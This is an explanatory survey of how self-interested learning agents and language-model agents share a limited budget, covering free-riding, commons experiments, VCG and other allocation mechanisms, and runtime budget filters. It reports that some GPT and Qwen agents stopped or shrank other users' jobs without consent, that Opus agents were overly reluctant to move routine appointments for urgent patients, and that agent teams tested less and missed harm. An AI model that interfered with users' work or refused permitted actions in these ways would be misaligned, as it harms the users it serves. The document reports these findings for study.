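Agents that maximize only their own rewards can cause two problems with a shared budget. One agent can use what the others leave unused, which changes how the budget is divided. All the agents can also use too much because each bears only part of the penalty for its own use, and the group can then exceed the budget.

### Taking what the others leave

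Suppose the three learners pay no price, and an operator cuts off the supply once they have used 12 units. If the first learner draws before the others, it takes 10 units and leaves 2, so welfare is at most 62 instead of 69. The first learner's tenth unit adds only 0.5 to its reward, while a first unit would have added 3.5 to the third learner's reward.

When learners act simultaneously, faster learners can still take more of the budget, just as earlier arrivals can when learners act in turn. Suppose all three start at zero, close the gap to the amount they want at a steady rate, and stop when the total reaches 12. At equal speeds they end up with 5.7, 4 and 2.3 units. If the third learns three times as fast as the others, they end up with 5, 3.5 and 3.5 units, and welfare falls from 67.3 to 63.75. This division is also an equilibrium, so further training doesn't undo the faster learner's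 gain.

Taking slack can also help the group, as when the first learner takes part of an equal share that the third has no use for. It becomes free-riding when the slack comes from a learner that could have used the units. Suppose the learners use 7, 4 and 1 units, and the second gives up one unit, which the first takes. The second learner's reward falls by 3.5 and the first's rises by 2.5, but the measured total is still 12.

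A common price doesn't prevent this. If the second learner limits itself to 3 units, the price drops from 3 to 2.5 and the other two share the unit it gave up. A learner that ignores the price also drives it up for the rest. If the first learner does this, it uses 10 units and the price rises to 5. The second learner then cuts back to 2 units and the third stops altogether. The first learner's reward rises from 45.5 to 50, while the combined reward of the other two drops from 23.5 to 12.

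### Paying only part of the charge

A designer who can read only the common meter might charge the learners jointly. The group's penalty is the price λ times its total use, and each learner pays a third of it. Learner i then maximizes

aᵢ·xᵢ − xᵢ²/2 − (λ/3)·(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

When a learner uses one more unit, its own penalty rises by only λ/3, because the other two learners bear the rest. With λ fixed at 3, which would be right if each learner bore the full penalty for its own use, the effective penalty is 1 per unit. The learners use 9, 6 and 3 units, a total of 18 against a limit of 12.

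If the multiplier λ adapts, it rises to 9, which brings total use, 21 − λ, back to 12. Each learner then incurs a penalty of 3 for every unit it uses. The incentive to free-ride remains, but it now results in a multiplier three times as high.

| Charging rule | First | Second | Third | Total | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays for its own use | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 3 |
| Each pays a third of the total, fixed price | 9 | 6 | 3 | 18 | 3 |
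| Each pays a third of the total, adapting price | 7 | 4 | 1 | 12 | 9 |
| First learner pays nothing, adapting price | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 5 |

The high multiplier has side effects. With a step size of 0.2 and a starting multiplier of zero, the learners exceed the limit by a total of 45 units before the multiplier settles, compared with 15 when each is penalized for its own use. Tripling the step size would remove this difference. If the algorithm caps the multiplier at 5, the learners settle at 16 units, which is over the limit. With a hundred learners, the multiplier has to reach a hundred times the value it would need if each were penalized for its own use. The factor N in Cao and colleagues' penalty prevents this dilution.

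It also matters whether the penalty is paid in real money or used only as a training signal. At λ = 9, each learner's third of the total penalty is 36, so the third learner incurs a penalty of 36 while using a single unit worth 3.5 to it. This does no harm in a training signal, because most of the penalty is for other agents' use, which the third learner can't change. If the penalty were real money, the third learner's owner would have good reason to leave.

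People also consume more when they pay a smaller share of the cost. In *The Inefficiency of Splitting the Bill*, Gneezy, Haruvy and Yafe invited groups of six to a restaurant and varied who paid. Diners who paid for themselves ordered food worth 37.3 shekels on average, compared with 50.9 when the six split the bill equally and 82.3 when the meal was free.

In a fourth version, each diner paid a sixth of their own bill and the experimenters covered the rest. Extra food then cost a diner as little as under an equal split, but it no longer cost the others anything. The average order was 57.4 shekels. If diners had held back for each other's sake when they split the bill, they should have ordered noticeably more in this version. The difference from the equal split was not statistically significant, but only 12 people took part in this version. Of the diners asked beforehand, 80% preferred paying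 individually to splitting the bill.

### A stock that regrows

In the examples so far, the size of the budget doesn't depend on how the agents behave. A fish stock or a pasture is different, because what the users leave today determines how much there is tomorrow.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) describes GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which five language-model agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents catch as much as they choose, and the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. The simulation ends after 12 months, or sooner if fewer than 5 tons are left.

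The group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 per agent, without harming the stock. If each agent tries to take 12 instead, the lake holds 100, 80 and 40 tons at the start of the first three months, and the third catch empties it. Each agent ends up with a total of 32 tons.

Now suppose one of the five cuts its catch to 2 tons. The group takes exactly 50 tons, and the lake refills every month. After a year, the other four agents have 144 tons each. The agent that saved the lake has 24, less than it would have had if it had let the lake collapse.

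When the lake is less than half full after the catch, each ton of fish left in it doubles. A sole owner would get both tons. But if five agents share the later catch equally, the agent that left the ton gets back only 0.4 tons, so it does better to take the ton now.

*The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) makes this argument about a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps the whole gain but bears only a fraction of the damage from overgrazing. Every herdsman reasons this way, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Each herdsman again faces a diluted charge, here in lost grass, but nobody on Hardin's pasture measures total grazing and raises the charge accordingly. Hardin's remedies were private property and "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", such as taxes and parking meters.

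The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that users often create such rules themselves, without a government or private owners. Ostrom and colleagues compiled case studies from around the world. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well, a larger share than among government-run systems. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where. The arrangements that lasted usually had clear boundaries, monitors who were accountable to the users, and penalties that started low and grew with repeated violations. The cases are not a random sample, since the researchers could use only those already described in enough detail, but they show that users do not always ruin a shared resource.

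Ostrom's laboratory experiments also show where Hardin's prediction holds. Groups of eight divided tokens between a safe investment and a common resource. Game theory predicted that each group would put 64 tokens into the common resource, although 36 would have earned the group the most. Groups that couldn't talk put in even more than 64, and those that could talk overused the resource less. Reinforcement learners that train separately are much like the groups that couldn't talk, since they can't make agreements.

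### Why trial and error finds depletion first

A learner receives its catch immediately, but the damage to the stock comes later and is hard to tell apart from the effects of other agents' catches. A single agent can learn in one step that a larger catch increases its reward, but learning that restraint can do so too requires several agents to hold back at the same time, long enough for the stock to recover.

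Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, studied this in a model based on commercial fisheries. Each agent could see only its own previous effort and reward, not the stock or the other agents. In their main setting, a small stock grows by a factor of about 2.7 per step, so it survives as long as the agents remove less than 63% of it per step. In a lake that holds 40 units when nobody fishes, 32 agents at full effort remove 40% of the stock per step and it survives, but 64 agents remove 80% and it dies out.

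Danassis and colleagues enlarged the fish stock in proportion to the number of agents, but larger groups still did worse. Groups of 8 and 16 learned to preserve some stocks that full effort would have destroyed, mostly by fishing at a moderate rate. Groups of 32 and 64 preserved the stock only where they could hardly have depleted it, and all of their agents fished at or near full effort.

An influential earlier experiment followed this process during training. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put twelve agents on a grid where they collected apples. Apples were more likely to regrow near other apples. The chance per step was 10% with more than four neighbouring apples, 1% with one or two, and zero with none, so a patch that the agents stripped bare stayed bare until the end of the 1,000-step episode.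 Agents could also fire a beam that removed another agent from the game for 25 steps, but firing it earned no direct reward. Each agent learned separately from its own rewards.

Training went through three phases:

1. **Naivety**, for about the first 900 episodes. The agents moved more or less at random, apples stayed plentiful, and total rewards were close to the highest they would ever reach.
2. **Tragedy**, until about episode 1,500. The agents had become good at collecting apples and used up the supply about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as much as when they had acted at random.
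3. **Maturity**. The agents learned to use the beam on one another. With fewer agents active at any moment, the apples could regrow, and total rewards recovered to slightly above their original level.

The recovery came from agents removing competitors, which reduced the number of harvesters to what the apples could support, rather than from agents showing restraint. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents harvested much less sustainably. A single agent on its own map, with no competitors to remove, learned to harvest sustainably.

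Perolat and colleagues then gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. It took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested sustainably inside, while the others mostly exhausted the rest of the map. In another test, the researchers gave all the agents the beam and added walls that made some areas easier to defend. Rewards became more unequal, because the first agent to learn how to guard an entrance could keep most of the apples behind it. Its lead faded on a map with equally productive areas but lasted where one area was richer.

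Exclusion thus protected the resource but reduced equality. Late in training, every agent did better with the beam than without it, whatever the others did, but the group's average reward was highest when seven of the agents didn't use it.

A population can also evolve some restraint. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) simulates thousands of agents that reproduce or starve in a similar world that never resets. Of 50 agents sampled at the end of one run, 9 held back when food was abundant and let it spread. When new agents appeared nearby, consumption rose, then fell again. But three of the five runs ended in collapse, and the detailed analysis covers only one of the other two.

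### Language-model agents on the lake

Language-model agents can work out from the rules that overuse will deplete a resource, so they don't have to learn this by trial and error. In GovSim they can also talk between catches. Even so, according to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), the original 2024 GovSim study found that only a small fraction of models sustained the resource, mostly because the agents failed to reason about long-term effects. Models have improved much since then, so that failure rate is little evidence of how current ones would perform.

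*Kant-Q* (2026) trains reinforcement learners on the same lake. When five learners shared a team reward, the lake survived all 12 months and they caught 113 tons each on average. However, the split was unequal, and in 16% of cases an agent took more than its sustainable share for the month. The reward depended only on the total, so some agents could overfish as long as others caught less. Agents can therefore free-ride even when none has a selfish goal. When the algorithm instead learned one action for all five, each caught 120 tons.

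*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five language-model agents write their own laws as short programs and vote on them. In the harshest setting, fishing can't support all five. The agents readily drafted laws that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. This shows that agents able to write suitable rules may still not adopt them. It shouldn't be taken as a failure of restraint, because voting to remove a colleague is very different from agreeing to catch less.

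Agents can also underuse a shared resource. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running one model, Sol, completed 6.00 jobs on average, and groups running Gemini completed 5.04. When each agent in a group saw a different number in its prompt, both averages rose to 7.25. Giving all nine agents the same number didn't have this effect, although it led to almost the same overall mix of requests. It seems that agents with the same model and information tend to make the same choice, and that the different numbers helped them choose differently.

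### One agent per user

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) provides the most direct evidence about shared budgets. It compares a coordinator (one agent serving all users) with a team of agents that each serve one user and can message each other. The users shared a token budget for computing jobs, a queue for merging software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

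| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The measure for the group orders and bookings was whether the final version honoured one user's explicit request. Coordinators' versions did so about twice as often as teams' versions.

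The token budget is the closest match to the three-learner example. Between 4 and 16 researcher agents each had a queue of jobs, and together the jobs needed more tokens than the budget allowed (288 million against 100 million in one scenario). Most of the teams' trouble did not come from greed. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16. Much of the loss in larger teams was associated with tokens spent on jobs that never finished.

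GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Like the beam in the apple game, the interference reduced competition for a resource that couldn't serve everyone, but it harmed the users whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

In the clinic, Opus 5's agents were often too reluctant to move routine appointments. Moving one was the only way to give an urgent patient a same-day appointment, but the agents frequently booked a later day instead, even when they had all the facts they needed. Firmer instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

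For the token budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a team lead with no jobs of its own. Teams with any version of the lead did better than the team without one, and leads told to rank jobs by value beat the coordinator in groups of 4 and 8. That instruction matches how the experiment was scored, which may partly explain their advantage.

The gap between coordinator and team reflects differences in information as well as selfishness. A coordinator has one set of priorities and also has every user's request in a single context. In the group-order tests, the relevant request was sent to the agent that placed the order in at least 94% of runs, but that agent had it in its context in only 47% to 67%. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, compared with 46% for retrying alone. Putting a price on the shared resource would not correct this messaging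 fault.

### When nobody is responsible for the total

Agents can neglect a joint limit even when they all have the same goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both targets was impossible, so the agents had to choose a compromise. They worked either alone or as a team of one manager and eight coders.

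With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A more capable model therefore does not guarantee a safer team, and results on one task are a poor guide to results on another.

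Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, noticed harm less often, and were less likely to fix the harm they did notice. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker in the recommender task.

The most reliable remedy was to name one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements for everyone. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably close the gap, and neither did peer review or a group chat. This resembles the diluted charge in that a duty shared equally by eight agents had little effect on any of them, although these agents shared no budget and gained nothing by doing less.

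### From small games to real budgets

The commons results apply only to budgets whose future supply depends on what the users leave, such as groundwater and fisheries. The lake is a better model for these than for capacities such as server time, which renew in full at every step, or for money, which doesn't regrow at all. A team that shares server time or money can waste it or divide it badly, but it can't destroy next month's supply by overusing this month's.

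The two mechanisms in the three-learner example also occur in other settings. Dilution requires only that part of a charge fall on others, and it appeared in the restaurant experiment, where people spent real money. Its size is harder to predict because the example assumes that each learner responds exactly to the price, while real learners respond late and noisily.

The phases that Perolat and colleagues observed are less likely to carry over. They depend on the regrowth rule, the beam and the learning algorithm, and the researchers call their own model reductionist. Ostrom's farmers and fishers solved the problem by negotiating or appealing to an authority, which the model's agents can't do.

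The language-model teams most resemble systems that companies already run, but they are weak evidence about learning because the agents in *Worse Together* and *Aligning AI Teams* didn't update their policies from rewards during the tests. Their hesitation reflects earlier training and the instructions they received. Further training on each user's own reward could replace it with the overuse seen in the older experiments.

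## Rules and incentives that hold self-interested learners to their share

An operator who wants to divide a budget by need has to find out what each agent needs, and self-interested agents have reason to exaggerate. Suppose the operator divides the 12 units in proportion to the amounts the three learners say they want. If they truthfully declare 10, 7 and 4, the third learner gets 2.29 units. If it declares 14 instead, it gets 5.42 units, uses 4 and wastes the rest. Its reward rises from 6.5 to 8, but welfare falls from 67.3 to 54.5.

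The other two can exaggerate as well. If all three declare the largest number the operator accepts, each gets 4 units and the declarations carry no information. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem for priority lanes on a motorway. If a controller admits the drivers who report the greatest urgency, every driver reports the maximum. The paper cites a 1980 theorem by Hylland about choosing among three or more outcomes without money. If agents may have any preferences, a rule that gives them no reason to lie and always picks an outcome that can't be improved for one agent without hurting another must choose an agent at random and give it what it likes best.

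Rules can do better when agents care only about their own amounts. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) studies computing pools in which each agent values every unit equally up to its demand. One truthful rule gives agents with small demands all they ask for and divides the rest equally among the others. In the three-learner example, each learner gets 4 units, and the third gains nothing by declaring more. But the rule ignores how much each unit is worth, so welfare is 60 instead of 69.

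### Charging each agent for the loss it causes

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, or VCG, uses money to make truth-telling the best policy. The agents declare how much they value different amounts, and the operator chooses the division with the highest total declared value. Each agent then pays the loss its presence causes the others:

payment of i = others' best total without i − others' total in the chosen division

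If the three learners are truthful, the operator gives them 7, 4 and 1 units.

| Learner | Own reward | Others' reward without it | Others' reward with it | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.5 | 32.5 | 23.5 | 9 |
| Second | 20 | 57 | 49 | 8 |
| Third | 3.5 | 68.25 | 65.5 | 2.75 |

For example, the other two learners could get the 7 and 4 units they want if the first learner were absent, and would earn 32.5 between them. They earn 23.5 when it takes part, so the first learner pays the difference, 9.

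After payment, each learner has the group's total reward minus an amount that its own declaration can't change. It therefore does best when the operator maximizes the true total, which requires a truthful declaration. If the third learner declared 14, it would get 7.67 units and pay 33.86 for a share worth at most 8 to it.

A common price in real money doesn't have this property. At a price of 3 per unit, the first learner keeps 24.5 after paying for 7 units. If it acts as though it wanted only 7.4 units at a price of zero, the price falls to 2.1, it buys 5.25 units, and it keeps 27.6. Understating demand helps less in large groups, where one agent hardly affects the price.

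VCG is truthful only if agents act separately. Suppose the first two learners agree that the second will declare 6 instead of 7. The second loses 0.33, but the first gains 2.83 and can compensate the second for its loss.

The payments also take 19.75 out of the group. If the operator returned this money in equal shares, the third learner could gain 0.76 by declaring 4.5 instead of 4, because a higher declaration raises everyone's payments.

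An agent also needs money to pay for its share. A truthful agent never pays more than its share is worth to it, but its reward isn't always cash, so it may still be unable to pay. Elokda and colleagues object that willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as urgency. They point to Manhattan's congestion toll, which took effect in January 2025 after decades of resistance, at a peak price of $9 instead of the $15 originally proposed.

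### When values have to be learned

VCG assumes that agents know what each outcome is worth to them and that the operator can calculate the best division. Reinforcement learners often don't know what an outcome is worth until they have tried it, and each division affects later states.

If the environment is known, the rule extends to long tasks. *Pessimism meets VCG* (2022) gives the payment as

pᵢ = V*(others) − V^π(others)

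Here V*(others) is the most the other agents could earn in total over the whole task if agent i's rewards didn't count, and V^π(others) is what they earn under the chosen policy π. When the task has only one step, this is the ordinary VCG payment.

V*(others) is hard to learn because it depends on a policy that nobody carries out. *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments* (2022) presents the first reinforcement-learning algorithm that learns these payments without prior knowledge of the environment. Its total shortfall from the ideal rule grows as T^(2/3) over T rounds, and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better. The average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many rounds.

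Truthfulness may slow learning. *VCG Mechanism Design with Unknown Agent Values under Stochastic Bandit Feedback* (2020) covers agents that learn how much they value something only after receiving it, and then report that value. It points to advertising auctions in which deterministic truthful algorithms can't achieve regret below order T^(2/3), and suggests that truthfulness also rules out √T regret in similar settings.

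These methods mostly assume that the environment resets after each round or episode. *Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops this assumption. Without resets, an untruthful bidder can steer the market into a bad state, and the algorithm may need many rounds to get it out. Leon and Etesami's algorithm changes its policy rarely, waits after each change for the market to settle, and keeps some randomness in its choices to keep exploring. They prove that, with high probability, it becomes approximately truthful and efficient.

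The proof requires that any state can be reached from any other in a single step. A market might come close to meeting this condition, but a budget that agents use up over time does not, because an empty budget can't refill in one step.

*Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) addresses agents that can't put a number on their costs. In its simulations, a grid operator pays households to reduce their heating or cooling and asks each which of two reductions it prefers. The operator estimates their costs from the answers and applies VCG to the estimates. The most a household can gain by lying shrinks as 1/√K, where K is the number of questions it answers.

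After 1,000 questions, a household that overstated its cost parameters by 0.2 in its answers gained at most 0.22 when the operator paid the estimated cost, but at most 0.01 under VCG. The simulation tested only four constant biases, and the households' true costs never changed. A learner's estimates of its own rewards change as its policy improves, so even an honest learner can declare the wrong values.

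### An auction for a resource with a limited chance of shortage

An agent may also be unsure how much it will use. Gautier, Lacerda and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Unit Auctions for Allocating Chance-Constrained Resources*, let agents include this uncertainty in their bids. Each bid has three numbers:

- k, the amount of the resource the agent wants;
- b, the reward it expects if it gets that amount;
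- ε, its chance of using more than k anyway.

An agent can submit many bids, each based on a different private plan. The auctioneer accepts at most one bid per agent and maximizes the sum of b, while keeping the total of k within the limit L. It must also satisfy

(1 − ε₁) · (1 − ε₂) · … · (1 − ε_N) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the tolerated chance of a shortage. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a standard solver can find the best combination.

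If the agents' use is independent, the left side is the probability that every agent stays within its own amount, which keeps the group within L. The group can also stay within L when one agent's overrun is covered by another's unused amount, so the rule is stricter than necessary. With 100 equal agents and δ = 5%, each may exceed its amount only about 0.05% of the time.

Gautier and colleagues tested the auction in the maze where robots can use a resource to move more reliably. In two-robot tests, planning for expected use broke the limit 25% to 50% of the time. Planning with Hoeffding's inequality left the robots at most 10% of the resource to plan with. The auction used about as much of the resource as a planner that treated both robots as one agent. That planner couldn't solve problems with more than two robots within 500 seconds.

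In the advertising problem, with up to 1,000 customers, the relaxed version of the Hoeffding method performed best but took much longer than the auction. The auction compared least favorably with the other methods when there were many customers and large budgets. Gautier and colleagues attribute this to the auction's deterministic plans and to the limited number of bids they allowed.

One approach for self-interested agents adds a charge based on the ordinary VCG payment. An agent that stays within its allotted amount pays nothing, and one that exceeds it pays the VCG payment divided by ε. If ε accurately gives the probability that the agent exceeds its amount, the average charge equals the VCG payment.

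Under this rule, an agent that exceeds its amount may owe more than it can pay. If the VCG payment is 2.75 and ε is 0.05%, it owes 5,500. The charge also doesn't stop an agent from overstating b if its plan can never exceed k, because that agent never pays the charge. It could declare a small positive ε to make its bid look ordinary. Gautier and colleagues propose statistical tests for agents that repeatedly overstate ε, but with values this small a test would need thousands of auctions. Their experiments cover only cooperative agents, so they don't test the charges.

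### Permits that agents can trade

With tradable permits, the operator issues 12 permits for one unit each and lets the agents trade them. If each of the three learners starts with 4 permits, the first buys 3 from the third at a price of 3 each, and they then use 7, 4 and 1 units. After the payment, their payoffs are 36.5, 20 and 12.5, the same as when they pay a common price and share the proceeds equally.

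The operator doesn't need to know what anyone's units are worth, but it must check each learner's use against its permits. A learner without money can still use its initial 4 units.

With so few traders, the third learner can gain by selling less. If it offers 2.25 permits, the price rises to 3.375 and its payoff rises from 12.5 to 13.1. Welfare falls slightly, from 69 to 68.6. Several sellers acting together could raise the price further.

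*Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy* (2026) applies a related idea to air traffic. Users who already hold slots trade them through auctions, using an artificial currency that is valuable only because it can secure future slots.

### Credits that agents spend and earn back

Karma systems use credits for resources that agents need repeatedly. In a typical version, agents bid credits, and the highest bidders get the resource and spend credits, which the system redistributes to everyone. An agent that exaggerates its need today has fewer credits when it really needs the resource. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) proves that such a system has an equilibrium with stable bidding rules.

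Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, tested this with 400 people in 20 groups. In each of 50 rounds, participants met in random pairs and bid for a resource, using no more credits than they had. A win was usually worth 1 point, but in urgent rounds it was worth 5 or 9, depending on the version.

Nineteen of the 20 groups did better than random allocation would have on average. The median gain was 5.2% when urgent rounds were common and worth 5 points, and 9.1% when they were rarer and worth 9. Always giving the resource to the person with the more urgent need would have gained about 33% and 50% in the two cases, so the participants achieved less than a fifth of the possible gain. Their most common mistake was bidding too much when they had little need. Only the lowest-scoring tenth of participants did worse than the corresponding tenth under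 random allocation, and many of them had stopped taking part.

These results concern people, and don't show whether reinforcement learners would learn to save credits. Karma also works only for needs that vary over time. The three learners' needs are constant, and if each gets back a third of all the credits spent, each can buy 4 units per round in the long run, which is the equal split again.

An agent that runs out of credits under karma can wait for the next redistribution. Running out has harsher consequences in systems that issue all credits at the start. In *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), the system treats all of an agent's later reports as zero once its balance is too low to cover the largest possible charge.

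Credits can also record who has lent resources to whom. Zahedi and Freeman give an example with three agents that each contribute 1 unit per round. Two of them want 2 units in every round, while the third wants nothing for two rounds and then 6 units. Under the truthful rule that ignores past rounds, the three agents receive 4, 4 and 1 units in total, although each wanted 6. With credits, the third agent can reclaim the 2 units it lent, so each agent receives 3.

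Repaying lenders can give agents a reason to lie again. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule can repay lenders in this way while also wasting nothing, treating all agents alike and making truth-telling the best policy over time. Their own rule, LendRecoup, gives up the last property. An agent can't gain in the current round by lying, but it may gain later. This is a weak safeguard against reinforcement learners, which train to increase their long-run reward.

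### Contracts, gifts and fines

Agents can also agree in advance to transfer reward to one another. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), a contract sets these transfers based on the state and the agents' actions. One agent proposes the contract, and any other can veto it. If all accept, the system makes the transfers automatically, so no agent can break the contract, though each still chooses its own actions.

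Suppose that without a contract the three learners would use 10, 2 and 0 units. The third could propose that they use 7, 4 and 1 instead. It would pay the first 4.5 for giving up 3 units and charge the second 8 for its 2 extra units. After these payments, the first two would have payoffs of 50 and 12, the same as before, and the third would have 7 instead of 0.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats maximizes welfare. As in the example, the proposer keeps the whole gain. The theorem assumes that agents can see the full state. A contract generally has to depend on everyone's actions too, unless the next state reveals who deviated. The theorem also allows transfers as large as the biggest one-step reward divided by 1 − γ, which is a hundred times that reward when γ = 0.99. It doesn't cover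 agents that can't transfer that much.

The experiments covered groups of 2, 4 and 8 learners in simple games and in simulations of traffic, pollution and harvesting. In the more complex simulations, learners with contracts earned a total reward close to or above that of a central controller given the same amount of training. A fully trained controller would do at least as well as the separate learners, so the cases where it earned less show how hard central training is.

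Voluntary gifts are weaker because nothing binds the giver. If the third learner promised the first a gift for leaving some units unused, it would have no reason to give it once the units were available. Christoffersen and colleagues note that gifts therefore can't change a game's equilibria. Fines between agents have a related problem if imposing one lowers the punisher's own reward, because each agent would prefer to leave the punishing to others.

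Language-model agents also respond to binding agreements. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four small games in which selfish choices hurt the group. Without added rules, the models chose selfishly throughout. Contracts and mediators helped most. A mediator is a program that announces its rules in advance and acts for every player that delegates to it. Repeated play worked much less well when the models kept meeting new partners. Cooperation under these rules increased in a simulation that selected for the strategies that earned most, so it did not depend on models putting the group's payoff ahead of their own.

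In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model negotiate contracts to exchange chips, which they use to cross a board of coloured squares. Each mostly has chips of one colour, so they often need each other's chips to reach the goal. In one version, a program transfers the promised chips automatically, and a player that lacks a promised chip when it is due scores zero for the whole game. The partner still doesn't get the chip, so the penalty discourages careless promises but doesn't compensate for broken ones. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better joint results than ordinary trading, but their models are well behind current ones, and every game had only two players.

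### Taking turns by a common signal

Agents may not need payments if they can agree on when to act. Danassis and colleagues gave the learners in their fishery one extra input, a number that cycles through a fixed sequence, like the days of the week. The number contains no information about the fish or the other agents, and each agent still maximizes its own reward.

Groups learned to use the number to take turns. In one run with four agents, two fished on odd numbers and two on even numbers. Without the number, all four fished at every step at about 40% effort. Two agents given a cycle of three numbers took turns fishing on the first two and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover.

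Across all settings with 8 to 64 agents, the signal raised total reward by 258% on average. This average includes a few very large gains, up to 3,306%, in settings where fish were scarce. Where fish were plentiful, the gain was below 10%. The length of the cycle didn't have to match the number of agents. Agents trained with a different learning algorithm, DDPG, never learned to preserve the stock, with or without the signal.

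The signal coordinates the agents but doesn't penalize an agent that fishes out of turn. Each agent sees only its own past effort and reward, so if one did this, the others could notice only that their catches had fallen. A convention that agents learned together might therefore break down if one of them kept learning or if a newcomer joined.

### What each rule needs to work

| Rule | What must be observed | Scope for collusion | An agent that cannot pay |
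|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | The operator needs every agent's declared values | Agents can understate their needs to lower each other's payments | Loses its share, even if the share is worth the payment |
| Auction for chance-limited resources | The auctioneer needs all bids and each agent's final use | Similar to VCG | Owes a rare but very large charge |
| Tradable permits | The operator needs each agent's use and permits | Sellers can hold back permits | Keeps its initial permits but can't buy more |
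| Karma credits | The system needs bids and balances | Agents can agree to bid low | Waits for the next redistribution |
| Binding contracts | The system needs the state and usually everyone's actions | Some agents can agree on terms that harm outsiders | Depends on the contract; in Wyse and colleagues' game, it scores zero |
| Common signal | Every agent needs the signal | Agents can act out of turn together | No payment is needed |

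All of these rules except the common signal also assume that an agent can't take more than it has bought, won or agreed to. For electricity or server time, enforcing that limit requires a meter for each agent and a way to cut the agent off.

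## Enforcing the limit in operation and testing that it holds

Agents that have learned to stay within a shared budget can still exceed it in operation. A Lagrange multiplier makes high-cost actions less attractive on average and is updated only after the cost has occurred, so it can't block an individual action that would break the limit.

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response*, Silva (2026) trained five software agents to defend a simulated company network over 500-step episodes. The team may restore infected machines at most 50 times per episode. Each restore removes the attacker but takes the machine offline. After every eight episodes, the algorithm compares the average number of restores per episode with 50 and adjusts the multiplier, lowering it if the average is below 50. With a design called ACD³-GAT, the team averaged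 48.2 restores but exceeded 50 in 13.8% of episodes.

The updates are also 4,000 steps apart. If the agents start to overspend early in a batch, the multiplier stays the same until the batch ends.

### A running account and a filter

A limit that must hold in every run needs a check before each action. The system keeps an account of what is left of the budget d:

balance = d − total cost so far

A filter allows the proposed action only if this balance covers the most the action could use. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that uses none of the budget, such as waiting. If the limit is a capacity, the balance resets to its full amount at every step.

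Enforcing the limit in operation requires a meter for the shared budget, a reliable upper bound on how much of the budget each action uses, and a fallback action that uses none of it. A drone in the air has no such fallback, because even hovering uses charge.

A filter also doesn't help divide the budget well. Without a price, the first learner can still take 10 of the 12 units if it draws before the others. At the right price, the three learners stay within the limit without the filter having to act. It therefore makes sense to let the price divide the budget and keep the filter for when the price fails.

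If agents train with the filter on, the algorithm has to learn from the action the agent took, not the one its policy proposed. Silva's algorithm does this and adds a small penalty whenever the filter replaces an action. Silva notes that these replacements can still bias learning.

### Ten agents and a balance of five

The simple filter fails when several agents act at once. If ten agents each read a shared balance of 5 and want to spend 1 unit, every check passes because 5 is more than 1. The agents spend 10 units, which is 5 over the limit. In the worst case, the balance is 1 and all ten agents spend, so the overrun is 9 units.

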